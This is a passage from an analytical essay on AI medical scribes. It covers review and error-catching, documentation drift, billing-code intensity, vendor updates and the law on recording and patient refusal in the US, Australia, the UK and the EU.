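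Patients can also catch errors. Green knew she had never taken mushrooms, so she caught an error that her urologist had missed. Inviting patients to read their notes gives the clinic a second reviewer who was at the visit. This can't be the main safeguard, because many patients won't read the note or won't recognize a wrong dose.

### How to test whether review works

Review is an adequate safeguard if serious errors are no more common in the notes doctors sign when using a scribe than in the notes they would write without one. Two kinds of study could show whether this is true.

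The first would plant errors in drafts and count how many remain after review. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a similar experiment, in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Researchers then checked whether the edits had removed the errors. A scribe version would need to omit facts as well as insert false ones, and to keep errors as rare as they are in practice, because doctors who find them often will stay alert. The doctors would work through a normal day's appointments, and the researchers would intercept the notes before any planted error reached a real record.

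This would take a fairly large study. Estimating a catch rate of around 85% to within five percentage points requires about 200 planted errors. With one error in every 20 drafts, that means about 4,000 notes, and more in practice because each doctor has consistent checking habits. UC Davis produced nearly twice that many in two months. Researchers could also randomly assign doctors different amounts of checking time, which would show employers how much review time they need to pay for if they mandate scribes.

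The second study would randomly assign visits to a scribe or to the doctor's usual method and record all of them with consent. Reviewers who don't know how each note was written would then compare the signed notes with the recordings. This would capture the errors that scribes prevent as well as the ones they introduce. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro want researchers to go further and compare patients' clinical outcomes. That would be the most convincing evidence, but the trial would have to be very large because few errors in a note lead to an injury that researchers can trace to the error.

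## How scribes change medical records over time

Mrs Pell's doctor could reasonably sign a note that leaves out her bad sleep, because she came about her chest. But if a scribe left poor sleep out of the notes for a third of the visits in which patients mention it in passing, and doctors accepted those drafts for the same reason, then after two years patients would appear from the clinic's records to be sleeping better than they used to.

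Documentation drift is a gradual change in the content and wording of medical records across many notes. An auditor who checks one note at a time can miss it, because drift can occur without any single note being wrong. It comes from consistent tendencies, such as leaving out patients' worries, which Draper and colleagues found in the scribes they tested. Mistakes that go in both directions largely cancel out across thousands of notes.

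Medical records were changing long before AI. *Clinician as editor* (Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues, 2024) describes how the long patient narratives of the early 19th century gave way to forms and standard terms. More recently, patients have gained access to their notes, and some clinicians have responded by writing more and others by writing less. Anyone who attributes a change in the records to scribes has to rule out causes like these.

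### One error, many copies

A single error can also spread through a patient's record after the doctor signs the note. *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to JMIR Medical Informatics, gives the examples of a wrong dose and an omitted mention of shortness of breath (Sorin and Klang, 2026).

Suppose Mrs Pell takes 20 milligrams of lisinopril, but her signed note says 10, and a nurse copies the 10 into her medication list. Three months later, a second doctor finds her blood pressure still high and prescribes 20 milligrams, thinking this doubles her dose. She keeps taking the same amount, her blood pressure stays high, and the record now wrongly shows that a higher dose did not help. A pharmacist, or anyone who checks the medicine box in her bag, could catch the mistake.

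If Mrs Pell had also mentioned getting breathless and the draft left that out, nothing in the note would show the omission, and the next doctor would not know to ask about it. Doctors often start a new note by copying the last one, so the omission would probably carry over into the next note and then the cardiology referral. Staff or software would choose billing codes from the same notes, and an AI tool that summarizes her chart before a visit would have nothing else to work from. By then several documents would agree, which would look like confirmation even though they all came from one draft.

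Sorin and Klang acknowledge that doctors spread errors by copying old notes before scribes existed. Scribes might reduce copying, since a doctor with a fresh draft has less need to paste in an old history. Their letter contains no data, and nobody seems to have measured how far scribe errors spread. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow information from the visit through the draft and signed note to later notes, referrals, orders and AI summaries, checking at each stage whether it was still correct, whether anyone had fixed it, and whether it affected care.

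### Higher billing codes

American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels, and higher levels pay more. The level depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. The note has to justify the level, so a fuller note can support a larger bill.

The best evidence that scribes raise these levels comes from Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. They compared 698 doctors at UCSF Health who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. They measured relative value units, which Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Relative to the other doctors, adopters gained 0.04 units per visit and 1.81 units a week. The weekly gain was worth $3,044 a year, but part of it came from seeing 0.8 more patients a week.

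At the same price per unit, 0.04 units is about $1.30 a visit. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the price difference between codes. With that range, the UCSF result is consistent with between one visit in 30 and one in 8 moving up a level. As in most of the JAMA study, the doctors chose whether to adopt the scribe, which may explain part of the result.

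Figures from vendors are larger. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a health system where level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%, bringing in $1,004 per clinician per month. That is about four times the UCSF figure, and it comes from a report on the financial return from one company's scribe. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a cancer practice where documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. It also cites the scribe maker Abridge, which reported that one of its customers had 14% more diagnoses of the kind that raise insurers' payments.

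Long-term trends are harder to interpret. Trilliant Health examined six health systems that had announced scribes and found that the share of established patients' visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But scribes spread widely only near the end of that period, and the analysis had no comparison group. New national billing rules also took effect in 2021, and *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that they immediately changed the mix of visit levels.

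Insurers have focused on hospital stays. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026). In the hospitals where diagnoses of anemia after childbirth grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with that diagnosis code rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in three years, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Milder anemia doesn't need a transfusion, so this gap alone is weak evidence that the added diagnoses were wrong. However, when one insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an unusually steep rise, fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria.

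That audit is good evidence of inflated coding at one hospital system, but it is poor evidence about scribes because the analysis did not separate hospitals with scribes from those without. Hospitals also buy other AI that searches charts for billable diagnoses. The same problem affects the insurers' newer estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*).

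The American Hospital Association (AHA) calls such claims unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients, the move of simpler care out of hospitals, and changes in coding rules. Companies that make AI billing tools blame the billing system itself, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). Everyone in this dispute has money at stake, but Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that "scribes are increasing coding intensity." GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, still calls the overall effect on spending uncertain in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026).

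Scribes probably do raise billing levels somewhat, but these studies say little about why.

### What a billing audit would compare

Dai and colleagues think higher codes often reflect work that doctors used to leave out of their notes. A busy doctor might treat Mrs Pell's chest pain and adjust her blood pressure medicine, but document only the chest pain. A scribe would record both, and the higher code would be correct. But the coding would be inflated if the scribe's draft listed insomnia as a problem the doctor assessed, when Mrs Pell mentioned it once and the doctor moved on.

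Coding can become inflated without fraud, which Trilliant Health considers unlikely because it would require a conspiracy across unrelated health systems. If a vendor adjusts its software to favour billable details, the notes of all its customers could shift even if every doctor acts honestly. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in denied claims, but that doesn't rule out inflated coding, because an insurer that checks a claim against an inflated note will find that the two match.

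Visits may also have changed. Doctors at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, placed more orders after it introduced scribes. Anna Schoenbaum, an executive there, told HealthTech's *Ambient AI Is Returning the ‘Joy Back to Medicine’* (2026) that conversations may have become more thorough, but that the cause was still unclear. If doctors are doing more for patients, that extra care, rather than better notes, could justify higher billing codes.

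An audit could separate these explanations by recording both scribed and typed visits, with consent. Coders who did not know how the doctor had written the note would assign one level from the recording and another from the signed note, then compare both with the bill. This invented example shows the pattern each explanation predicts for similar visits:

| Explanation | Level the recording supports | Level a typed note supports | Level a scribed note supports |
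|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller capture | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Inflated coding | 3 | 3 | 4 |

If scribes had changed the visits themselves, recordings of scribed visits would support higher levels than recordings of typed visits. The auditors would then have to judge whether patients needed the extra care.

Dai and colleagues recommend randomly checking signed notes against the audio, and Trilliant Health says the evidence needed for such audits already exists. GAO is less optimistic because some products keep neither the recording nor a transcript. To run these checks, a clinic using one of those products would have to ask some patients to let it keep their recordings longer.

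Higher billing codes would raise some patients' costs even if the codes were accurate. PHTI points out that a patient who pays a percentage of the bill pays more when the clinic codes the same visit at a higher level. None of the sample consent scripts described earlier mentions this.

### Wording and clinical reasoning

Researchers have measured the length of notes, but little else about their style. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarizes a study in which doctors with a scribe spent modestly less time on notes but produced longer ones. Doctors do not seem to trim drafts much. At Included Health, a US telehealth company, the scribe's draft of the patient's history was on average 4% longer than the version clinicians submitted, according to *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden*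 (2025). This compares drafts with their edited versions, so it doesn't show how long the notes would have been if clinicians had written them alone.

A longer note may preserve more of the patient's story or just take longer to read. Altschuler and colleagues worry that language models will smooth out contradictions in that story. A patient might say that stairs make her chest tight and, five minutes later, that she carried the shopping upstairs yesterday without trouble. The draft could keep only the first remark, although the second might matter to a cardiologist. The concern is reasonable, but the essay supports it only with argument and the experience of one author, a doctor who tried a scribe and found that it missed things he knew from treating a patient for years. No one has measured whether notes have also become more alike, though they probably have where thousands of doctors edit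 drafts from the same model.

Doctors also change how they talk to get a better note from the scribe. Benjamin Slovis, an emergency doctor at Temple Health in Philadelphia, used to listen to a patient's heart and lungs in silence. He told HealthTech that he now says aloud what he hears, and that patients enjoy it. This habit has a drawback when doctors slip into technical terms, as Bender and Muldowney heard. Both points rest on a few people's accounts.

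Slovis described a more serious problem with how the tools record doctors' reasoning. They recorded the day's plan well but left out the doctor's overall summary of the case unless the doctor said it aloud, and many users complained. A doctor may have good reason not to say it aloud, for example if she thinks cancer is possible but unlikely and wants a test result before frightening the patient. Unless she adds her reasoning to the note afterwards, the next doctor will see which test she ordered but not why.

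Writing a note can also be part of thinking about the patient. In *AI Scribes, Efficiency, and Professional Meaning*, the physician jamesstein18 describes about three decades in which trainees drafted the notes for roughly three-quarters of the physician's outpatient visits. The physician remembered those patients less well and was often slower to respond when their test results arrived weeks later. This is one doctor's recollection, and the trainees also took the history and examined the patient, so not writing the notes may not fully explain the difference. The physician also concedes that billing rules and templates had already bloated many notes so much that automating them might lose little.

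Altschuler and colleagues propose training doctors to edit the scribe's notes, restoring ambiguity and rewriting the assessment themselves. This might protect the doctors' reasoning, though Altschuler and colleagues accept that it could use up some of the time the scribe saves.

### Updates and templates

A vendor can change the notes of every customer overnight, whereas a doctor's writing habits change slowly and affect only that doctor's notes. Topaz and colleagues cite one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million visits in little more than a year, or roughly 40,000 visits a week. If an update made the scribe omit a detail from one more note in every hundred, about 400 notes a week would change, and each doctor would see an affected note about once every four months.

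A doctor may not know when the model behind a scribe has changed. Included Health's scribe, for example, sends each request through an internal layer to an outside transcription or language-model company. The operator of a system like this could switch models without changing what the doctor sees on screen.

Templates influence notes too. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a scribe at Stanford's emergency department that fills in sections for the history of the present illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. If a vendor added headings for sleep and alcohol, both would probably appear in more notes, even if patients said the same things as before. This could be an improvement, but a researcher who later found a rise in recorded drinking might wrongly conclude that patients were drinking more.

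No published study seems to have measured how an update affected signed notes. The Wisconsin team's two-week checks, described earlier, look for unexplained shifts in documentation figures. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes similar monitoring of how often clinicians used the scribe and how long they spent on notes. Neither figure would show that a new version had started leaving out patients' worries.

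### People who never agreed

Even if Mrs Pell refuses to have her own visit recorded, the use of scribes in other patients' visits may affect her premiums. If scribes raise billing levels, insurers may raise premiums for everyone they cover. Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy PwC that medical costs for employers' health plans will rise 9% in 2027. PwC names scribes and similar software among the largest causes.

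Insurers can also respond by paying doctors less. In October 2025, Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them, according to Dai and colleagues. A practice that types its notes could lose money under such rules without having gained any from a scribe. PHTI says the hospitals and practices without these tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent.

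Drift could also change how doctors read typed notes. Once they are used to long scribed notes, they may assume that a patient didn't have a symptom if a short typed one doesn't mention it. This is speculative, but patients who refused the scribe would bear the risk. Consent forms cannot address such effects, because the patient who signs is often not the person affected. Health systems and regulators would have to monitor these effects even if every recorded patient had agreed freely.

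A mandate makes that monitoring harder. The UCSF study had a comparison group only because 867 doctors did not adopt the scribe. Stanford's emergency study compared visits in which doctors chose to use the scribe with visits in which they chose not to. A formal mandate would eliminate such comparison groups. A practical mandate would leave a few typed notes, but they would make a poor comparison because most would come from doctors determined to avoid the scribe or from unusually sensitive visits.

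Health systems have reasons, described earlier, to encourage frequent use of scribes, which leaves fewer typed notes. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* set 48% as the lowest acceptable rate of use and considered it when allocating licences. Notes from before scribes arrived are an imperfect substitute for current typed notes, because billing rules, patients' access to records and the patients have changed since.

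### How to measure drift

The most convincing study would recruit doctors willing to work either way and randomly assign them to use a scribe or write their own notes for about three years. A new billing rule or an ageing population would affect both groups, so a growing difference between them would be due to the scribe. UCLA's trial had this design but lasted only two months.

Researchers would compare the notes' length, how often they mention worries or normal findings, and their similarity to one another. They could also count expressions of doubt, such as "possibly", which *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares between drafts and final notes. For a random sample of visits, recorded with consent in both groups, they would carry out the billing audit and trace errors into later records as Sorin and Klang propose.

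Changes in billing would take the least time to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 60% to 62% in the share of visits billed at a high level takes about 9,300 visits in each group, and more once each doctor's consistent coding habits are taken into account. UCLA's trial had roughly 24,000 visits per group, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Error propagation would take years to detect, because patients have to come back before anyone can reuse their notes.

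Updates to the scribe need a separate test. With the patients' permission, the health system would keep a few hundred recordings and run them through the scribe several times before and after each update. The conversations would be identical, so any difference in the notes larger than the normal variation between runs would come from the software.

An employer that already requires a scribe could randomly reserve 5% of visits for typed notes. This is weaker than randomizing by doctor, since someone who edits scribe drafts all day may start to type in the same style, but it would preserve a comparison group. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would type one note, which would take little more than an extra minute if the UCLA estimate of time saved is right.

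## What the law says about recording and refusal

A patient gives one answer to a question about a scribe, but her answer has several legal consequences. A clinic has to deal with five separate questions:

1. May it record the visit?
2. Must it disclose that it uses AI?
3. May it withhold care from a patient who refuses?
4. May an employer require clinicians to use the scribe?
5. Who may obtain the recording or reuse it?

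Most of the relevant laws predate AI scribes, and courts have only begun to apply them to this technology. The laws are much clearer about secret recording than about recording that a patient knows about but feels unable to refuse.

### Why US informed-consent law may not apply

American courts developed informed consent in cases about surgery and other treatment, where a doctor must disclose the important risks. A patient who sues usually has to show that an undisclosed risk occurred and injured her, and that disclosure would have led to a refusal. An AI scribe doesn't treat anyone, and informed consent claims are meant for physical injuries, whereas a patient who discovered that a company had kept a recording of her voice would have lost some privacy. If a wrong dose in the note harmed her, she could sue for ordinary malpractice, and her consent to the scribe would hardly matter.

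California law may offer one way around this. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had developed a commercial cell line from a leukaemia patient's cells without telling him. The state's Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose research or financial interests that could affect medical judgment. A doctor who was paid by a vendor for recordings would be in a similar position, but one who only used the vendor's product probably would not.

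HIPAA covers scribes but rarely requires a patient's permission. A clinic may use identifiable health information for treatment, payment and its own operations without written authorization, and writing notes falls within those purposes. The vendor must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what it may do with the information. The law firm Feldesman puts this agreement first in its advice to clinics. A patient can ask a clinic not to share her information in this way, but the clinic usually doesn't have to agree.

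HIPAA generally requires a vendor to have the patient's authorization before using identifiable recordings to develop an unrelated product. But HIPAA no longer applies to the recordings once identifying details are removed to its standard, and a clinic's contract can let the vendor remove them. Patients also can't sue under HIPAA, so those who object to a recording have to rely on other laws.

### What all-party consent laws add

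The federal Wiretap Act usually lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or another legal wrong, so the doctor's consent is normally enough under federal law. About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, have all-party consent laws, which forbid recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. The law firm Alston & Bird warns clinics that HIPAA "is not a complete shield", and a clinic in one of these states could follow HIPAA and still record illegally.

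Where the law requires everyone to agree to a recording, that includes the doctor and Mrs Pell's son, whom nobody asked. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* notes that in California both patient and clinician must generally agree before the recording starts.

These laws may do little for a patient who agrees reluctantly. Under Washington's statute, a reasonably effective announcement of the recording is enough to obtain consent. California's statute protects only conversations that people reasonably expect to be confidential, and courts can infer consent from what a person does after receiving notice. A patient who is told to accept the scribe or go elsewhere, and who stays and talks, may therefore find it hard to sue under either statute. No court seems to have decided whether the pressure would invalidate her consent.

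Consent to the clinic's recording might not extend to the vendor. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act limits when outsiders can listen in on calls, and judges disagree about when a software company is an outsider. Some treat it as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder. Others call it an outsider if it is capable of using the data for its own benefit, even if it never does. A federal judge adopted this "capability" test in *Ambriz v. Google* in February 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Another judge applied it to an AI assistant that takes pizza orders (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025).

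Law360's *Hospice Provider Can’t Dodge Wiretapping, Privacy Lawsuit* (2025) reports a similar case in health care, in which a customer of an end-of-life care provider could proceed with a claim over AI recording of phone calls. In all three cases, the judge assumed the allegations were true and decided only whether the claims could continue. The rulings are also more relevant to telehealth than to in-person visits, where patients can more easily use section 632, the state's all-party consent rule, because they don't need to prove that the vendor is an outsider.

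### The lawsuits over unannounced recording

Jose Saucedo says he learned from his visit notes that a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego had recorded his July 2025 appointment. His proposed class action, filed in state court that November, alleges that Sharp recorded patients with Abridge's scribe without telling them or letting them opt out. He also alleges that the notes falsely stated that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented" (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*).

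Accounts of the lawsuit differ on where the false consent statements came from. De Marco reports an allegation that Abridge inserted them automatically, while Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* describes an accusation that the clinic documented consent without asking patients. If the software did insert them, they would be fabrications, and a clinic that counted them to measure consent would find that every patient had agreed.

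According to the lawsuit, Sharp apologized to Saucedo and told him that the vendor might keep the audio for about a month. Saucedo wants damages, corrected records and a court order against using the scribe without proper consent. Sharp and Saucedo's lawyers declined to comment to de Marco.

His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California allows damages of $5,000 per illegal recording even if the patient suffered no financial loss, so one violation per patient for 100,000 patients would total $500 million. That figure assumes the lawyers could prove every case, but it shows why a small lapse in a consent procedure can be a large financial risk.

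In April 2026, three patients brought a similar proposed class action in federal court against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems that use Abridge. The patients did not sue Abridge. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), their lawyers allege that the patients received no clear notice that the scribe would record them or send the audio to outside servers.

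The patients also argue that the health systems violated California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act by disclosing information to Abridge without authorization. This argument looks weaker than the recording claim. The complaint quotes the Act's general ban on disclosure but leaves out the words that introduce its exceptions. One exception covers companies that process medical data or provide other administrative services for a clinic, and a scribe vendor may qualify. The federal Wiretap Act claim is also difficult because the doctors took part in the conversations and presumably agreed to the recording.

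In the newest case, a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio in federal court in November, alleging that it used Abridge during her children's visits without meaningful informed consent, according to WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). The family had used the hospital's mental health services and emergency department. The hospital told Van Alstin that it "strongly" disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, 2026).

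The mother cannot rely on an all-party consent law, because Ohio lets one participant record a conversation. She may have a stronger claim over what happened to the recordings afterwards. Ohio courts recognize a claim against hospitals that disclose private medical information without authorization, though the hospital could reply that it is allowed to send audio to its own contractor. Van Alstin writes that the case already has class-action status, but a judge normally decides on that status long after the complaint is filed.

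Pennsylvania's recording law gives patients stronger protection. Plaintiffs in a class action there allege that health care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*).

As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether the recordings in these cases were lawful, and no party seems to have announced a settlement. In all of the cases, patients say that nobody properly asked for their consent. None of the cases directly addresses whether a clinic may announce the recording and turn away anyone who refuses.

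### Who may reuse the recording, and who may hear it

In one of these suits, the Dayton mother alleges that Abridge used the hospital's recordings to improve its products, turning families' disclosures into "raw materials" for AI. In another, Potter Handy alleges only that processing Sutter and MemorialCare recordings "may involve" access for purposes such as model improvement. The Dayton allegation is more serious, but the mother will need evidence from contracts and Abridge's systems to prove it. It will also matter whether anyone removed identifying details before the recordings were used.

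Patients themselves may struggle to get a copy. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, the Washington case described earlier, the state's health information law gave Gail Raphael a general right to her recorded health information, except for information compiled and used "solely" for certain purposes, including administrative ones. Henry reports that on 7 August 2026 the judge interpreted "administrative purpose" as the internal operation or use of an institution, and found that helping doctors write notes qualifies.

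The word "solely" could matter in a later case if a vendor also used the audio to improve its product, because a patient could argue that the recording no longer served only the clinic's internal operations. The ruling applies a Washington statute and comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts. HIPAA separately gives patients a right to see records that a clinic uses to make decisions about them. It is unsettled whether this right covers a scribe's audio.

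The medical associations also wanted to keep such recordings out of lawsuits, but the reported ruling covers only patients' requests under the state's health information law. A patient who sues for malpractice can ask for evidence through the court, so the clinic might still have to produce the recording if it exists.

### Disclosure rules and therapy

California's law on AI in medical communications fits scribes poorly. Since January 2025, clinics have had to disclose when generative AI writes clinical communications to patients, according to Paubox, an email security company, but a chart note is primarily a record for clinicians. The law also exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, which should include most letters that a doctor drafts with a scribe and then checks.

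States have set stricter rules for therapy. Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires therapists to give written notice and obtain consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session. The governor signed it on 13 April 2026, and it took effect on 14 July, according to the law firm Orrick.

The original bill, as published by the Maine Legislature, would have required therapists to explain how long they stored session data, how they deleted it, and whether anyone used it for training. Accepting general terms of use would not have counted as consent, and clients could have withdrawn it. Legislators amended the bill before passing it, so those details may differ in the final law.

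According to a machine-written summary on the bill-tracking website BillTrack50 (2026), therapists in Maine cannot deny services to clients who refuse this use of AI. The original bill had no such clause, so an amendment may have added it. If the summary is accurate, therapy clients in Maine have a legal right to refuse the scribe and keep the appointment, which many patients elsewhere lack.

Illinois passed a similar law in 2025 that requires written consent, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The lawyers writing for Mondaq think it covers ambient scribes. Starting on 1 January 2027, a rule from Arizona's behavioral health board will require therapists to obtain and document informed consent before providing services that involve AI, according to Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. They reported in May that California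 and Vermont were considering bills on AI in behavioral health.

One version of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) required client consent if AI recorded, transcribed or processed identifiable therapy conversations. The next version required consent only for recording. A therapist could then dictate a summary of the session and have AI turn it into a note without asking the client, even if the client objected to AI drafting alone.

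### Refusing patients and directing clinicians in the US

A private American practice can usually decline a new patient who refuses a scribe, because doctors have no general duty to accept everyone. But hospitals that participate in Medicare must examine people who come to their emergency departments and stabilize those in danger, with or without a recording. A practice that suddenly drops an existing patient risks a claim for abandonment. Disability law might protect someone whose psychiatric illness makes recording distressing, if typing the note would be a reasonable adjustment.

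HIPAA generally bars a clinic from making treatment conditional on a patient signing a HIPAA authorization. Ordinary use of a scribe doesn't need an authorization, so this rule does not stop a clinic from insisting on the scribe. But it would generally stop the clinic from turning away patients who won't let a vendor use their identifiable recordings for the vendor's own products.

American employers can fire most employees for any lawful reason, so they can usually require clinicians to use new software. In a state where everyone being recorded must consent, that includes the clinician, but an employer could argue that she consented by continuing to work under a policy she knew about. If she obeyed an order to record a patient who had refused, she might break a criminal law herself.

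Clinicians with a union have more protection. Federal labour law requires private employers to bargain with the union over significant changes to working conditions, and a scribe that affects workload or discipline would probably count. The employer has to bargain in good faith, but neither side has to accept the other's terms, which is one reason a dispute like Kaiser's can last so long.

### Australia

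State law partly determines whether an Australian doctor may record a visit without consent. New South Wales generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree before it is recorded, while Victoria and Queensland let a participant record it without the others' consent. The federal Privacy Act covers private clinics of any size in every state and generally requires consent to collect health information. Under the privacy regulator's guidelines, consent must be voluntary, which depends on what alternatives a person has and what happens if they refuse.

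Under a rule like the Melbourne psychiatrist's, a patient who is turned away may have no legal claim unless the practice discriminated unlawfully. But the patients who stay have agreed under pressure, which makes their consent easier to challenge. The practice might reply that it didn't need consent, because the Act has an exception for some health information that is necessary to provide care. No court or regulator seems to have resolved this for a scribe.

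Professional guidance is clearer than the statutes. Ahpra, the health practitioner regulator, tells clinicians to obtain informed consent and warns that recording a private conversation without it may be a crime. Like the RACGP's guidance, Ahpra's is not legislation, but a disciplinary body could consider it if a patient complained.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, deals with safety rather than consent. According to its published position, software that only transcribes or summarizes a conversation is generally not a medical device. Software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment generally is one, and the supplier must register it. The classification depends on the purpose the manufacturer intends, so a scribe that adds a diagnosis by mistake might remain outside the rules, even though the error could affect care in the same way as a deliberate suggestion.

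Australian employers can give staff lawful and reasonable directions, but privacy law can limit those directions. Jeremy Lee, a sawmill worker in Queensland, lost his job for refusing to sign in with a fingerprint scanner. In *Lee v Superior Wood* (2019), the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, decided on appeal that his dismissal was unfair. The Privacy Act required his consent to collect the fingerprint data, and the tribunal added that consent under threat of dismissal would probably not have been genuine.

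A doctor who refuses a scribe could cite this decision, but her case would be weaker. Lee's fingerprint data was a type of sensitive information that requires consent. An ordinary recording of a doctor's voice may not fall into that category unless the software uses it to identify her. The health information in the recording is mostly about the patient, whose consent the clinic may need separately.

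Patients can generally ask for personal information that a clinic still holds, which could include a recording. Using health information for a secondary purpose usually requires consent, unless that purpose is directly related to the original one and the patient would reasonably expect the use. Properly de-identified data falls outside the Act. In 2025 the privacy regulator ended an inquiry into a radiology company that had supplied scans for AI training, after finding that the company had de-identified them well enough. A conversation would be harder to de-identify, because patients mention names, jobs and family events, and a voice can identify someone.

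### The UK and the European Union

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the UK's version of it require a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of several. A public hospital can usually rely instead on its public task of providing care, along with a provision that allows the use of health data where necessary for treatment.

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given. According to the law's introductory text, this is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. A patient who depends on a hospital faces such an imbalance. She could also withdraw consent at any time, which makes it an unreliable basis for keeping medical records.

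This reasoning could leave the patient with less control over the scribe, because a hospital that does not rely on her consent doesn't need her to agree. But it must still tell her who will use her data, why and for how long, and it must collect no more than it needs. If the hospital relies on its public task, she can object, and it must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A hospital might struggle to argue that it must record her when a doctor can type the note, though nobody seems to have tested this in court.

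In the UK, doctors also owe patients a separate duty of confidentiality. For ordinary care, the NHS usually relies on implied consent because patients would expect staff to share their information. But many patients who expect their doctor to write a note won't expect a company to process a recording of the visit. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects them to seek permission before making recordings as part of a patient's care. A clinic may therefore have to ask the patient even if it doesn't rely on consent under the GDPR.

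NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, published in April 2025, gives organizations most of the responsibility. They should assess data protection and clinical safety risks before using a scribe, and clinicians should review its output. These duties, and the device registration the NHS expects from vendors, apply regardless of how many patients agree, which is close to what critics of individual consent want.

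The UK and EU member states can have further rules on refusal and recording. The NHS Constitution gives patients a right not to be refused access to services on unreasonable grounds, so an NHS clinic would probably struggle to justify turning someone away just for declining a scribe. A private clinic has more freedom. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without permission can be a crime, so a doctor needs agreement to record regardless of the hospital's legal basis under the GDPR.

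Consent is also a doubtful legal basis for recording employees, so an employer has to justify recording clinicians on another basis, such as a legitimate interest in accurate notes, and record only what that purpose requires. A signed consent form would not make excessive recording lawful. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff.

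European patients have a better chance than Raphael of obtaining their recordings, because the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data even if the clinic doesn't count it as part of the medical record. Clinics can withhold some information, for example to protect other people, and they can't provide audio they have already deleted. A vendor that uses identifiable recordings to develop its own products is legally responsible for that use and needs a legal basis for it, separate from the hospital's basis for writing a note.

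### The five questions by jurisdiction

| Question | United States | Australia | UK and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the clinic record? | Usually with one participant's consent; about a dozen states require everyone's. **Unsettled:** consent under pressure. | State recording laws differ; privacy law generally requires consent. | The GDPR does not always require consent, but professional or national rules may. |
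| Must it disclose AI use? | No general federal rule for scribes. Maine and Illinois require consent in therapy; Arizona will from January 2027. | Professional guidance expects informed consent. | Patients must be able to learn how and why the clinic uses their data. |
| May it withhold care? | Usually, outside emergencies. **Unsettled:** whether Maine's final law forbids this in therapy. | Usually, outside emergencies. **Unsettled:** whether patients who stay consent freely. | The NHS needs reasonable grounds. **Unsettled:** whether refusing a scribe could be one. |
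| May an employer require use? | Usually, subject to bargaining with any union. | Yes, if the direction is lawful and reasonable. **Unsettled:** how far the fingerprint case applies. | Possibly, if the employer can justify the recording without relying on consent. |
| Who may obtain or reuse the recording? | One Washington court denied a patient access. **Unsettled:** access elsewhere and the vendor-training claims. | Patients can generally request it; secondary use usually needs consent unless the data are de-identified. | Patients can generally request it; vendors need their own legal basis to reuse identifiable data. |

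## What a scribe must do when nobody can refuse it

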